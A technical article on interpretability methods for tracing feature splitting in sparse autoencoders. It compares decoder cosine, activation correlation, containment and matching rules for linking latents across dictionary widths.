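| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

A child falls below a threshold $\theta$ when $a$ exceeds $\sqrt{1/\theta^2 - 1}$. Leask and colleagues use thresholds of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope, which correspond to $a = 1.02$ and $a = 2.29$. A large enough $a$ puts a true child below any threshold, however low. Such a child would be labelled novel, which is partly right because much of its direction is new. At $a = 2$, four fifths of the child's squared length lies along $r_i$, which the parent does not represent at all.

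The model is a little too pessimistic, because a narrow dictionary need not place its latent exactly at $p$. If one latent has to cover $k$ equally common and equally strong children, the direction that reconstructs them best is their average. Each child's cosine to that average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + a^2/k}{1+a^2}}$$

As $a$ grows, this falls towards $1/\sqrt{k}$ instead of zero. With two children, neither can score below 0.71, so a threshold of 0.7 would catch both. Templeton and colleagues found eleven San Francisco latents in their widest dictionary, and with eleven children the minimum is 0.30. The score is therefore most likely to miss children in large families. It may also miss a rare child in a small family, because the average is weighted towards the common children.

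The size of $a$ depends on the SAE as well as on the concepts. If the wide dictionary still has a general punctuation latent that fires on commas, that latent already supplies $p$, so the comma latent has to add only $r$, and its cosine with the parent is 0. If the general latent doesn't fire on commas, the comma latent must supply $p$ too. Shi and colleagues describe a range of intermediate cases of absorption, in which more and more of the parent's contribution moves into the child's decoder direction. When $p$ and $r$ are equally strong, a complete transfer gives $p + r$ and a cosine of 0.71, while half a transfer gives $0.5p + r$ and a cosine of 0.45. So the more cleanly the wide dictionary separates the general part from the specific part, the harder it is to find the children by direction.

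At the other extreme, *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) models a split in which every child has exactly the parent's direction and the children differ only in when they fire. This is the case $a = 0$, where every cosine is 1. The paper also proves that direction and activation do not constrain each other, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. Siblings in this model share a direction but never fire on the same input. It is also possible for two latents with perpendicular directions to always fire together, for instance when they represent two concepts that always occur together at the same strength.

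Another weakness is that the score compares a wide latent with only one narrow latent at a time. A wide latent that combines three perpendicular narrow directions in equal parts has a cosine of 0.58 with each, and one that combines four has a cosine of 0.50, even though the narrow dictionary contains every direction needed to build it. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, found a similar problem between layers. In Pythia-160M, they looked for cases where a latent already in the residual stream and a latent in the MLP's output jointly predicted a latent in the next layer. They found 38,125 cases where removing the MLP latent strongly changed the result. In 88% of these, neither contributor had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the latent it helped to produce, and in 62% neither reached 0.4. These percentages describe causal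 links between layers, so they do not carry over to dictionaries of different widths, but in both settings a sum of directions can have a low cosine with each of its parts.

### The scores in GPT-2

Leask and colleagues plotted each latent's highest cosine similarity to any latent in the 768-latent dictionary, for all latents in their 1,536-latent dictionary. Many scores are close to 1, with a long tail of lower scores. At a cut-off of 0.7, 879 latents (57%) have a close match in the narrower dictionary and 657 do not. When they compared dictionaries of equal width, 94% of latents met the same cut-off, so differences between training runs probably explain only a small part of the tail.

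The pair with a cosine of 0.99 belongs to the cluster. The 879 wide latents above the cut-off can't all be one-to-one matches, because the narrow dictionary has only 768 latents, so at least 111 of them must share their nearest neighbour with another wide latent. Splitting would produce this pattern, but so would near-duplicates or composed latents that happen to point partly towards the same component.

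The "make sure" latent is in the tail, and its three nearest neighbours in the narrow dictionary have cosines of around 0.3. That is more than eight standard deviations above the mean for random directions, and over two and a half times the highest cosine expected by chance among 768 of them. But Leask and colleagues found no counterpart for the latent among these neighbours. Either the latent and its neighbours share something too faint to notice in the examples, or the chance level for uniform random directions is much too low for this space. An empirical null could help decide between these explanations.

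*Llama Scope* interprets a similar score in the opposite way. One of its case studies gathers 36 latents from three dictionaries around the theme of threats to humanity. The least similar pair has a cosine of 0.28, which *Llama Scope* treats as evidence that the latents are related. Both interpretations could be right, because a cosine of 0.3 doesn't mean the same thing in every model. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, and random directions there are much closer to perpendicular.

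It doesn't have one within GPT-2 either. By the arithmetic above, a child in a family of eleven could score 0.30 against its true parent, the same as "make sure" scores against seemingly unrelated latents. The narrow SAE's extra reconstruction error where the "make sure" latent fires is still better evidence that the latent is novel.

### Similarity within one dictionary

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun and colleagues also tried to measure splitting without a second dictionary, by comparing each latent with its closest neighbour in the same SAE. They reasoned that split latents tend to have similar directions, so a dictionary with more splitting should have closer neighbours. On layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, they compared a standard SAE with two kinds trained to preserve the language model's output. All three degraded the model's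 predictions by about the same amount. The standard SAE's mean nearest-neighbour cosine similarity was 0.166 higher than that of the SAE trained on output alone, and 0.04 higher than that of the SAE also trained to preserve activations in later layers.

They interpreted this as a sign of more splitting in the standard SAE, but warned that the measure does not capture differences in meaning between close directions. The proof by Suvorikova and colleagues supports the warning, since two latents can have the same direction yet never fire on the same input.

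Braun and colleagues also report in the appendix that mean similarity rose as the number of latents in use fell, which they called perhaps surprising. If larger dictionaries split more, it should have fallen. They describe the rise as indicating less splitting, although in the main comparison they interpret high similarity as a sign of more splitting. They suggest that similarity may depend more on sparsity or on how well the SAE preserves the model's output. Their runs can't separate these explanations, because the total width was fixed and the number of latents in use changed only as a side effect of the sparsity penalty. The three SAEs in the main comparison also differed in sparsity, with L0 ranging from 27.5 to 69.4.

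Olmo and colleagues offer another reason why neighbours might be close. They developed an SAE that accounts for each latent's effect on the language model's loss, and its latents had closer neighbours on average than those of other designs. They then sampled latents with distant, middling and close neighbours, and measured how fast the loss changes along each direction. In their SAE, the average rate was 38% higher for latents with close neighbours than for those with distant ones. In an ordinary TopK SAE, it was 8% higher. An SAE may therefore place more latents where small differences have a larger effect on the loss, but Olmo and colleagues say it is unclear whether this leads to more harmful splitting. They also suspect that the lowest similarities belong to latents that never fire. Such latents would lower a dictionary's average similarity for reasons unrelated to splitting.

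Even a reliable version of this measure could not identify a parent, because in the geometric model different relationships can produce the same cosine. Two siblings with $a = 0.5$ have a cosine of 0.8, and so do a parent and child with $a = 0.75$. Two siblings with $a = 1$ have a cosine of 0.5, and so do composed latents for "blue square" and "blue circle", which share one of their two components. If the parent exists only in the narrow dictionary, a child's nearest neighbour in the wide dictionary will usually be a sibling. The cosine is also symmetric, so it can't show which of two latents is broader.

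Related latents may not have similar decoder directions. In some of the hierarchies Peng and colleagues tested, a parent disappeared as the dictionary grew, then reappeared at larger widths. Once a parent has its own latent again, its children no longer need to carry the shared component, so in the geometric model the similarity between them disappears. The family would still be in the dictionary, but its nearest-neighbour cosines would suggest little splitting.

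Despite these doubts, decoder cosine is still used. *C²R* (2026), a training method meant to reduce splitting and absorption, pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary and weights a penalty by the square of their cosine. For the siblings in the table above, the weight would be 0.64 at $a = 0.5$ and 0.04 at $a = 2$, so the penalty would have little effect on a family whose members differ strongly. *DECODE* (2026), a tool for diagnosing poor explanations of latents, relies less on the cosine. Its users look at a histogram of decoder similarities to find pairs worth checking, then read the two latents' activating examples together and label each pair as incoherent splitting, coherent separation or unsure. *DECODE* then trains a classifier on these labels to label the remaining pairs, using decoder similarity and statistics about when the two latents fire.

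## Comparing latents by when they activate

Activations can show which of two related latents is broader, because a general latent fires on more inputs than a specific one. Decoder cosine is symmetric, so it can't make this distinction. To compare activations, a researcher runs the language model on a body of text, passes the same activation vectors through both SAEs, and records when each latent fires and how strongly. This takes much more compute than comparing weights, and the result depends on the text used.

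### What each measure detects

Let $a_n$ and $b_n$ be the activations of a narrow and a wide latent on input $n$, with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. Their Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_n (a_n-\bar a)(b_n-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_n (a_n-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_n (b_n-\bar b)^2}}$$

Activation similarity is high when two latents fire on the same inputs and their strengths rise and fall together. Peng and colleagues use this measure and sum over every text, including the large majority where neither latent fires. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for several language models, also includes zero activations, because an input on which only one latent fires shows a difference between the two. If the sums covered only inputs on which both fire, a child latent whose strength followed its parent's would score 1, just as a duplicate would.

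The activation cosine is the same formula without subtracting the means:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_n a_n b_n}{\sqrt{\sum_n a_n^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_n b_n^2}}$$

For latents that rarely fire, the mean activations are close to zero, so the two measures give nearly the same value. According to Leask and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues used the activation cosine to measure how similar two latents are. A masked version sums only over inputs on which one chosen latent is active. If that latent is the child, the measure ignores the other inputs that activate the parent, so a child that fires on only a small share of the parent's inputs can still score highly.

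The other two measures use only $A$ and $B$, the sets of inputs on which the narrow and wide latents are active, not how strongly they activate. The Jaccard index is the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union, $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$. Containment is $|A \cap B| / |B|$, the share of the child's active inputs on which the candidate parent is also active. Dividing by $|A|$ instead gives reverse containment, the share of the parent's active inputs on which the child is also active. For binary latents, the cosine masked on the child's inputs is the square root of containment.

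Four invented pairs of on/off latents show how the measures differ:

| Pair | Pearson | Jaccard | Containment | Reverse containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates, each on 1% of tokens, sharing 90% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Parent on 1%, child on 0.1%, entirely inside the parent's set | 0.31 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Two latents, each on 1%, sharing 32% | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
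| Dense latent on 50%, unrelated latent on 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

Pearson correlation gives the true child the same score as a pair that only overlaps. Containment distinguishes the two, but it also gives the unrelated latent in the last row a score of 0.50.

### Why correlation misses true children

The low correlation for the true child follows from how often the two latents fire. Suppose the parent is active on a fraction $p_p$ of inputs and the child on a smaller fraction $p_c$, always inside the parent's set. Their covariance is $p_c - p_p p_c$, and an on/off latent with rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. The correlation is therefore

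$$r = \frac{p_c(1-p_p)}{\sqrt{p_p(1-p_p)\,p_c(1-p_c)}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_c(1-p_p)}{p_p(1-p_c)}}$$

With $p_p = 0.01$ and $p_c = 0.001$, this is 0.31. No pair of on/off latents with these rates can have a higher value, because the child already activates only when the parent does.

When both latents are rare, the highest possible correlation is close to $\sqrt{p_c/p_p}$, the square root of the share of the parent's inputs that the child covers. A correlation of 0.7 requires the child to cover at least about half of them. Three children that split the parent's inputs equally would each reach at most about 0.58, and eleven, as in the San Francisco family, about 0.30. Peng and colleagues use 0.7 as their default threshold for both activations and directions. That is reasonable for finding latents that persist, but it would reject most of the children in any large family. The Jaccard index falls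 even faster as the share shrinks, because for a nested pair it equals the share.

Real activations vary in strength, which can raise or lower the score. In the model of a split that Suvorikova and colleagues use, each child copies its parent's activation on its own part of the parent's inputs. The activation cosine between child and parent is then the square root of the child's share of the parent's energy (the average squared activation), so strong activations count for more. If a child covers a tenth of the parent's inputs but the parent fires three times as strongly there as elsewhere, that tenth holds half the energy, and the cosine is 0.71 instead of the 0.32 it would be if the parent fired equally strongly on all its inputs. If the parent fires more weakly on the child's inputs than elsewhere, the cosine is lower than it would be with equal activations.

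The ceiling also applies to comparing latents by their effects on the language model's output. Suvorikova and colleagues measure how the output changes when they remove each latent's contribution. If the output depends linearly on the activation vector, the similarity between two latents' effects (their causal similarity) is their activation cosine multiplied by the cosine between their decoder directions after the model maps them to the output. The second factor cannot exceed 1, so a child with an activation cosine of 0.32 to its parent cannot have a causal similarity above 0.32, even if both change the output in exactly the same direction.

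### Comparing containment with the base rate

Containment has no such ceiling, since a child that activates only when its parent does scores 1 however rarely it activates. Its weakness is that dense latents, like the one in the table, score high even against unrelated latents. A latent active on half of all tokens will contain about half of any unrelated latent's inputs, and one active on 95% will pass almost any threshold.

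Dividing containment by the parent's base rate, the fraction of all inputs on which the parent is active, corrects for this. The ratio, called the *lift*, is 100 for the true child in the table and 1 for the unrelated latent. Lift is not sufficient by itself either. A candidate parent active on one input in 10,000 has a lift of 500 with a latent if it is active on just 5% of that latent's inputs, which is far too little overlap to make it the parent.

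Peng and colleagues combine containment and lift to find parents and children within their widest Gemini dictionary. They count a latent as active on a text when its activation exceeds 0.05. A pair qualifies only if:

- the child is active on at least 100 texts, and the two latents are active together on at least 100;
- the parent is active on more texts than the child;
- containment is at least 0.70, using the lower end of a 95% confidence interval;
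- reverse containment is at most 0.50;
- the lift is at least 5.

Some of these conditions exclude real families. Because containment cannot exceed 1, a lift threshold of 5 rules out every parent active on more than 20% of texts. The limit on reverse containment rules out any child that covers more than half of its parent. If a parent splits 60/40, the rule can find only the smaller child. The larger child's correlation with the parent can reach about 0.77, so a correlation threshold of 0.7 could catch it. The two rules are nearly complementary, so a researcher looking for all of a latent's children would need both.

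Other papers use looser or stricter thresholds. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on embeddings of scientific abstracts and looked for related latents within each SAE. They divide the number of abstracts on which both latents fire by one latent's firing count and keep values above 0.1. A latent active on more than 10% of abstracts would pass this threshold with almost any partner by chance. Such latents should be uncommon, since the average latent in their smallest SAE is active on about 0.5% of abstracts. A later step also keeps only the strongest connections. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) requires a containment of 0.9 and weights each input by the child's activation, so inputs on which the child fires weakly have little influence.

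### How much text rare latents need

The precision of a containment estimate depends on how often the child fires, not on the total number of tokens. Peng and colleagues therefore use the lower end of the confidence interval. If the parent is active on 90 of a child's 100 inputs, the lower end is 82.6%, and if it is active on 900 of 1,000, the lower end is 88.0%. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* accepts latents active on as few as 20 of 500,000 samples. By the same formula, 18 out of 20 gives a lower end of about 70%.

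A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens reaches 100 activations in about 10 million tokens, and one that fires once in a million takes about 100 million. The average latent in Leask and colleagues' widest GPT-2 dictionary would get there in about 220,000. A corpus sized for the average latent would therefore contain almost no activations of the rarest ones, which are often the narrow latents most likely to be children.

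Activations within a document are not independent, so even these counts can mislead. A latent that fires 100 times in one article about the Presidio provides little evidence about other articles. Suvorikova and colleagues estimate uncertainty by resampling whole documents rather than tokens, but their 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time in a simulation where a few rare documents had a large influence. A researcher should report how many documents and how many tokens a rare latent fires in. Peng and colleagues also warn about their own intervals, because some of their texts may be duplicates and they test a very large number of pairs.

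### Avoiding a comparison of every pair

Peng and colleagues compared activations on their full corpora of about 89.8 million texts for Gemini and 89.2 million for Nemotron. The latents in their two widest dictionaries, which have 65,536 and 131,072 latents, form 8.6 billion pairs. To avoid computing a correlation for every pair, they first compressed each latent's activations into 512 numbers with CountSketch.

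CountSketch randomly assigns each text a sign and one of 512 buckets. For each latent, it multiplies the activation on each text by that text's sign, then sums the results in each bucket. Both dictionaries must use the same buckets and signs. When two latents fire on the same text, the signs cancel and the product of their activations contributes fully to the comparison. When they fire on different texts that share a bucket, the contribution is as likely to be negative as positive, so these collisions average out to zero. Comparing two latents' lists of 512 bucket totals therefore approximates comparing their activations over all 90 million texts.

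For each latent in either dictionary, Peng and colleagues use these sketches to select 32 candidate partners in the other. They then compute the exact correlation of every candidate pair over the full corpus and keep the five partners with the highest correlations for each latent. The final matching uses pairs that were kept for either latent and have a correlation of at least 0.7. Because the sketches can miss pairs, the number of matches is a lower bound on what an exhaustive search would find.

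At a threshold of 0.7, the bound is probably close. For unrelated latents, the random error in a sketched correlation has a standard deviation of roughly $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044. If the errors are approximately normal, about 32 of 131,072 unrelated latents would score above 0.15 by chance. A true correlation of 0.7 is far above that level. But a child covering 1% of its parent's inputs has a correlation of at most 0.1, so it could easily be missing from the parent's 32 candidates. Searching from the child works better when the narrow dictionary is small, because fewer unrelated latents can outscore the parent by chance.

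The limit of five has a similar effect. A parent with eleven children can keep only five of them in its own list, and each of the other six links is kept only if the parent is among that child's five best partners. The method therefore suits finding close matches, which is what Peng and colleagues used it for. A version for finding small children should keep more candidates and rank them by containment.

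*SharedSAE* uses a shortcut that errs in the other direction. It compares separately trained SAEs by matching each latent to its most correlated partner, provided that both fire at least 10 times. Several latents can share a partner, so the result is an upper bound on the agreement that any one-to-one matching could achieve. With only 10 firings, the best of thousands of candidates can also correlate highly by chance.

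### Agreement with decoder cosine

Leask and colleagues compared activation similarity with decoder cosine for their two narrowest GPT-2 dictionaries. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the two scores had an $R^2$ of 0.87. This supports their use of decoder cosine, which takes less compute, for pairs above that cutoff.

The $R^2$ of 0.87 leaves out all pairs that score below 0.5, where many children lie. In the geometric model of a split, a true child in a family of eleven can score as low as 0.30. The figure also includes many persistent latents, which score near 1 on both measures and can produce a high $R^2$ even if the measures agree less well for splits.

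The comparison also covers only one doubling of width, which limits how many large families can appear. Suppose a parent's children are equally common and equally strong, and the specific part of each is half as strong as the shared part. With two children, each has a decoder cosine of 0.95 to the parent and an activation cosine of 0.71. With eleven, the decoder cosine falls only to 0.90, but the activation cosine falls to 0.30. If there were many such large families between the two GPT-2 dictionaries, the two cosines could hardly agree as well as they do. Between 768 and 98,304 latents, where one parent may have dozens of children, the agreement could be much worse.

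O'Neill and colleagues matched latents across SAEs of different widths by decoder direction, then looked at where the matched latents fired. Pairs with very high cosine similarity also had similar activations. Other wide latents fired on some but not all of the abstracts that activated their nearest neighbour, and a few shared almost no activations or meaning with it. These selected examples don't show how common each case is, but they confirm that the latent with the nearest direction is sometimes the wrong parent.

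Two latents with similar directions can also fire on very different inputs. In Peng and colleagues' Gemini dictionaries of 512 and 2,048 latents, the best detector of words beginning with "a" in each dictionary points mostly along the direction of the "a" latent in the widest dictionary, with coefficients of 0.91 and 0.92. The detector at 512 latents picks out 96% of words beginning with "ab", but the one at 2,048 picks out only 24%, because a separate "ab" latent fires on most of them instead. Such cases may help explain why, at 4,096 latents, 72.6% of Gemini latents persist by direction but only 59.7% by activation.

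*Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares two ways of matching latents, by decoder cosine and by average activation on each of 50,000 images. Its dictionaries were trained from three seeds on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Both matchings rank the competing training methods in the same order on three measures of consistency. This agreement supports using either matching to choose a training method, but the two could still pair many latents differently. Averaging over an image also hides whether two latents responded to the same part of it. Testing how well the scores agree for splits would require sampling pairs across the whole range of decoder cosines, including pairs with high containment but low cosine.

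### Corpus, competition and thresholds

An activation score can change with the corpus used to compute it, even if the SAEs stay the same. On a corpus of recipes, a latent for ovens might fire only where a latent for cooking also fires, which would make it look like a child of the cooking latent. If articles about pottery were added, the oven latent would also fire without the cooking latent. The safest choice is to compute scores on varied text that resembles the SAEs' training data and to check important links on a second corpus.

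Suvorikova and colleagues measured this effect with five SAEs of 64 latents, trained from different seeds on a small model of children's stories. They calculated the best way to divide each latent's activation energy among partners in another SAE, first on stories about animals and then on stories about families. The average mismatch between SAEs differed by only 2.6% between topics, but the share going from specific groups of latents to particular partners differed significantly in 91 of 120 tests. As with a change of seed, the overall score can stay stable while the links between particular latents change. The overall difference between topics did not generalize to three larger models, where it was indistinguishable from zero with ten seeds.

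Competition between latents can also hide a link. In a TopK SAE, a latent ranked just below the top $k$ has zero activation, even if its concept is present. On a text that mentions many things, the parent may fall below the cutoff while the child still fires, which lowers containment. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an SAE learns the right decoder direction for a feature, but the latent rarely fires because others almost always outrank it. Activation matching would miss that feature, although decoder matching would find it.

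Tracing a split between two dictionaries partly avoids this problem, because the parent and child are in different SAEs and do not compete with each other. Latents within one wide dictionary do compete, and if the general latent does not fire where the specific one does, as in absorption, containment between them drops towards zero. The specific latent may still fire only when the corresponding latent of the narrow dictionary fires. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* also warns that reduced co-activation between latents with similar directions can prevent a hierarchy from appearing in the activations.

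The cut-off for calling a latent active also affects containment. If a parent has an activation of 0.04 on all of a child's inputs, containment is 1 with a cut-off of zero but 0 with Peng and colleagues' cut-off of 0.05. The learned thresholds in JumpReLU SAEs can have the same effect, and they differ from latent to latent. Choosing a cut-off is harder when comparing across widths, because the same value may be strict for one dictionary and lenient for the other.

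Removing the cut-off lets in false children instead. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes three latents that all met the containment condition for the same parent. One of them represented an unrelated concept and fired only on inputs where the parent's activation was low. The parent was not a dense latent, so comparing containment with its base rate might not have exposed the mistake. Weighting inputs by the child's activation would not help either, because the weak activation is the parent's. Recalculating containment at several cut-offs for the parent is a more useful check. A false child like this one should disappear as the cut-off rises, but so will a true child if the parent fires only weakly on its inputs, so someone still has to read the texts before rejecting the link.

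## Turning similarity scores into links and family trees

To link latents using similarity scores, a researcher needs a rule for deciding which pairs count as matches, and that rule limits what the links can represent. Some rules can't represent one latent splitting into several, however high the scores are.

### Four rules applied to one table

Suppose a narrow dictionary has two latents, A and B, and a wide dictionary has five. Their decoder cosines are:

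| | Wide 1 | Wide 2 | Wide 3 | Wide 4 | Wide 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow A | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Narrow B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.73 |

At a threshold of 0.7, five pairs qualify: A with latents 1, 2, 3 and 5, and B with latent 5.

The nearest-neighbour rule links each wide latent to the narrow latent with the highest cosine, if that cosine reaches the threshold. Latents 1, 2 and 3 go to A. Latent 5 goes to B because 0.73 is higher than 0.71. Latent 4 gets no parent because its highest cosine is 0.12. A has three children and B has one, although latent 1 is so close to A that it may be A's counterpart.

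Another approach draws a line between every qualifying pair. This produces a bipartite graph, in which lines run only between the two dictionaries. A connected group contains all the latents that can be reached from one another along these lines. Here A, B and latents 1, 2, 3 and 5 form one group, because latent 5 joins A's relatives to B. Leask and colleagues swap latents between dictionaries in groups like this.

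The largest one-to-one matching keeps as many lines as possible without using any latent twice. It contains two pairs, B with latent 5 and A with latent 1, 2 or 3.

Exclusive matching accepts a pair only if neither latent has another qualifying partner. It accepts no pairs here, because A has four qualifying partners and latent 5 has two.

| Rule | Result | Can it represent a split? |
|---|---|---|
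| Nearest neighbour, wide to narrow | A has three children, B has one | Yes, with one parent per child |
| Connected groups | One group of six | Yes, but without showing which latent is whose child |
| Largest one-to-one matching | Two matches | No |
| Exclusive matching | No matches | No |

Latent 4 is unmatched under every rule, which makes it a candidate for a novel latent.

The largest matching can pair A with either latent 1, at a similarity of 0.95, or latent 3, at 0.72, since both give two matches. The assignment algorithm that Paulo and Belrose used would pair A with latent 1, because it maximises average similarity. The choice doesn't affect the number of matches, but tracing a latent's history requires the closer pair.

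A small change in a score can alter the results of some rules but not others. If the cosine between A and latent 5 fell from 0.71 to 0.69, the group of six would break into a group of four and a pair, and exclusive matching would accept B with latent 5. The nearest-neighbour links and the number of one-to-one matches would stay the same. As Peng and colleagues point out, lowering the threshold can never reduce the size of the largest matching, but it can reduce the number of exclusive matches by introducing competing pairs. For example, A and latent 1 would be an exclusive match at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.7.

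### Persistence across widths

Peng and colleagues use the largest one-to-one matching to measure how much of a dictionary survives as width grows. They match their dictionary of 4,096 latents separately with each of five wider ones, from 8,192 to 131,072, and call a latent persistent if all five matchings include it. They find that 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents persist when matched by decoder direction, compared with 59.7% and 66.4% when matched by activation correlation. A second Gemini dictionary of the same width matched only 87.0% of the directions, so width doesn't explain all of the losses.

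These percentages don't measure how many latents split. A persistent latent can have any number of children. In the worked table, A would count as persistent because it has a one-to-one match, even though latents 2 and 3 may be its children. A latent that fails to persist may have split, but its similarity score may instead have fallen just below the threshold, or one of the five matchings may have paired its only partner with another latent.

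A latent that matches a parent by direction may be one of its children. In the geometric model of a split, a child whose specific part is half as strong as the shared part has a cosine of 0.89 with its parent. If the parent disappeared from the wide dictionary, this child could be matched to it, and the parent would still count as persistent. Activation correlation is less prone to this error, because an on/off child must fire on about half of its parent's inputs to reach 0.7. The activation figures are therefore better evidence that most latents at this width survive with roughly the same scope.

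Latents that persist as the dictionary grows tend to be more prevalent than those that don't. Peng and colleagues measured a latent's prevalence as the share of texts on which its activation exceeds the median positive activation in its SAE. In dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more prevalent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 82% of the time for Gemini and 82% to 92% of the time for Nemotron. The association was weaker at the smallest widths. Their theory predicts this pattern, since it proposes that a dictionary recovers the most prevalent features first and keeps them as it grows. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that frequently active latents also reappear more reliably when only the seed changes, so the pattern is not specific to changes in width.

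A second comparison, with k-means clustering, is more directly relevant to splitting. K-means assigns every text to exactly one group, so its groups shrank as Peng and colleagues increased their number. If latents simply divided into finer ones, they should likewise fire on fewer texts as SAEs get wider. Instead, the wider SAEs had about as many common latents as the narrower ones and a longer tail of rare ones. Peng and colleagues treat this as descriptive evidence, because width and k partly determine how often latents can fire.

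The persistent set also depends on some arbitrary choices. Suppose that in each of two wider dictionaries, there is only one latent that two narrow latents can match, and both qualify for it. One of them persists if the algorithm matches it at both widths, but neither persists if the algorithm matches one at the first width and the other at the second. Peng and colleagues fix the order in which their software considers latents, which makes the result repeatable, but it is still arbitrary.

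Comparing the largest matching with exclusive matching would roughly show how often narrow latents have several close partners. When Peng and colleagues compared SAEs trained on different text, exclusive matching paired 25% to 57% of directions and the largest matching paired 26% to 59%, which suggests that few latents had several close partners. A much larger gap between the two methods on dictionaries of different widths would suggest splitting, although near-duplicates would also produce one.

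### Following latents through three or more widths

There are two ways to trace a latent through a series of dictionaries. One is to compare the narrowest dictionary directly with each of the others, as in the persistence measurements. The other is to link latents in dictionaries of neighbouring widths and follow the links. This can show intermediate stages, such as a San Francisco latent becoming two latents and then eleven, but errors accumulate along the chain.

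Cosine similarity limits how far a chain can drift. If two successive links each have cosine $c$, the cosine between the first latent and the last can be as low as

$$2c^2 - 1$$

If two consecutive links each just meet the usual cosine threshold of 0.7, the cosine between the latents at the two ends can be as low as −0.02, so two valid links can connect perpendicular latents. To guarantee a cosine of 0.7 between the ends, each link needs a cosine of at least 0.92. The worst case occurs only when both links turn the direction the same way. If the turns are unrelated, the cosines roughly multiply, which gives 0.49 for two links of 0.7. By the same estimate, links of 0.95 would leave a cosine of about 0.70 over the seven steps between Leask and colleagues' eight GPT-2 dictionaries.

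When a latent is compared directly with two wider dictionaries, it may have a partner with a cosine of 0.7 in each, but these partners can be perpendicular to each other. A latent's persistence across widths therefore doesn't imply that its partners represent the same thing.

A chain can also go wrong by fixing an ancestor too early. Suppose a latent in the widest dictionary has cosines of 0.55 with A and 0.50 with B. A direct comparison would assign it to A. But if its nearest neighbour in the middle dictionary has cosines of 0.50 with A and 0.60 with B, the chain would assign it to B. If each step gave the right parent 90% of the time and the errors were independent, a seven-step chain would be entirely correct only 48% of the time.

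O'Neill and colleagues traced latents across three TopK SAEs, with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, using the nearest-neighbour rule without a threshold. They used a separate set of three SAEs for each of two corpora, about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts.

One astrophysics family looks like an ordinary split. All three dictionaries have a general latent for periodicity, or detecting periodicity, and the wider ones add more specific latents to the family. One of these, found only in the widest dictionary, represents quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars, galaxies with a jet pointing towards Earth. Its direction is very different from those of the other latents in the family, but its subject makes the link to periodicity plausible.

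In another case, the rule groups latents with unrelated meanings. A latent for luminous blue variables, a type of unstable massive star, appears at every width. In the widest dictionary, it also becomes the nearest neighbour of a latent for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models, which describe the structure of the universe, and one for Lyman break galaxies, a type of distant galaxy. These two latents don't resemble each other or anything in the narrower dictionaries. O'Neill and colleagues consider them novel and suggest that the similar abbreviations LBV, LTB and LBG might explain the grouping. Accepting every nearest neighbour gives them a false parent, as it does for the earthquake latents in Claude 3 Sonnet.

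By contrast, a latent for O-type stars, another class of massive star, recurs without splitting. Each dictionary has exactly one such latent, and the cosine similarity between any two of these latents is above 0.98.

The three SAEs differ in k as well as width, with k rising from 16 to 32 to 64 as the SAEs get wider. When O'Neill and colleagues compared other combinations, they found that nearest neighbours became less similar as either k or width increased, and that raising k had this effect at every width they tested. The blazar latent may therefore have appeared because the SAE could use more latents per abstract, because it had more latents to allocate, or both. O'Neill and colleagues also searched for latents with near-identical partners at all three widths, using a cosine similarity above 0.95. With k at 16 they found over 1,100, more than a third of the narrowest dictionary, but the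 number fell sharply at higher k.

O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether chains agree with direct comparisons. For each latent in the narrowest dictionary, they found its descendants in the widest one, both by matching the two dictionaries directly and by going through the middle one. If latents split cleanly, both methods should give the same set. The sets were identical for some latents, but nearly all of those sets had three members or fewer. For most other latents, the overlap between the sets ranged from 0 to 0.6. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the changes in k, which they say leave latents poorly aligned. Even so, their chains are not reliable enough to establish the membership of a large family.

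Chains can also break when a general latent disappears at one width and returns at a larger one. For example, the best "a" detector in Peng and colleagues' Gemini dictionaries picks out about 95% of "ab" words at 512 and 131,072 latents, but misses most of them at 2,048. An activation-based chain may therefore break at 2,048, even though a direct comparison between 512 and 131,072 would succeed. The persistence measure has the same weakness because it requires a match at every width.

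It is therefore safest to link latents between neighbouring widths, which suggests the stages of splitting, and also to compare latents directly with the starting latent, which tests whether the chain has drifted from it. Where the two methods disagree, a researcher should report both candidate ancestors.

### Why the result is a graph

A family tree allows each latent one parent, but latent 5 in the worked table has two plausible ones. Its cosines of 0.73 with B and 0.71 with A are close to the 0.71 that an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions would have with each. Latent 5 might therefore combine A and B, as "blue square" combines a colour and a shape. The nearest-neighbour rule assigns it to B alone because of a difference of 0.02, which a new seed could easily reverse.

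Keeping every qualifying link solves the problem, but it produces a directed graph instead of a tree, because a latent can have several links leading into it. The graph has no loops, because every link runs from a narrower dictionary to a wider one.

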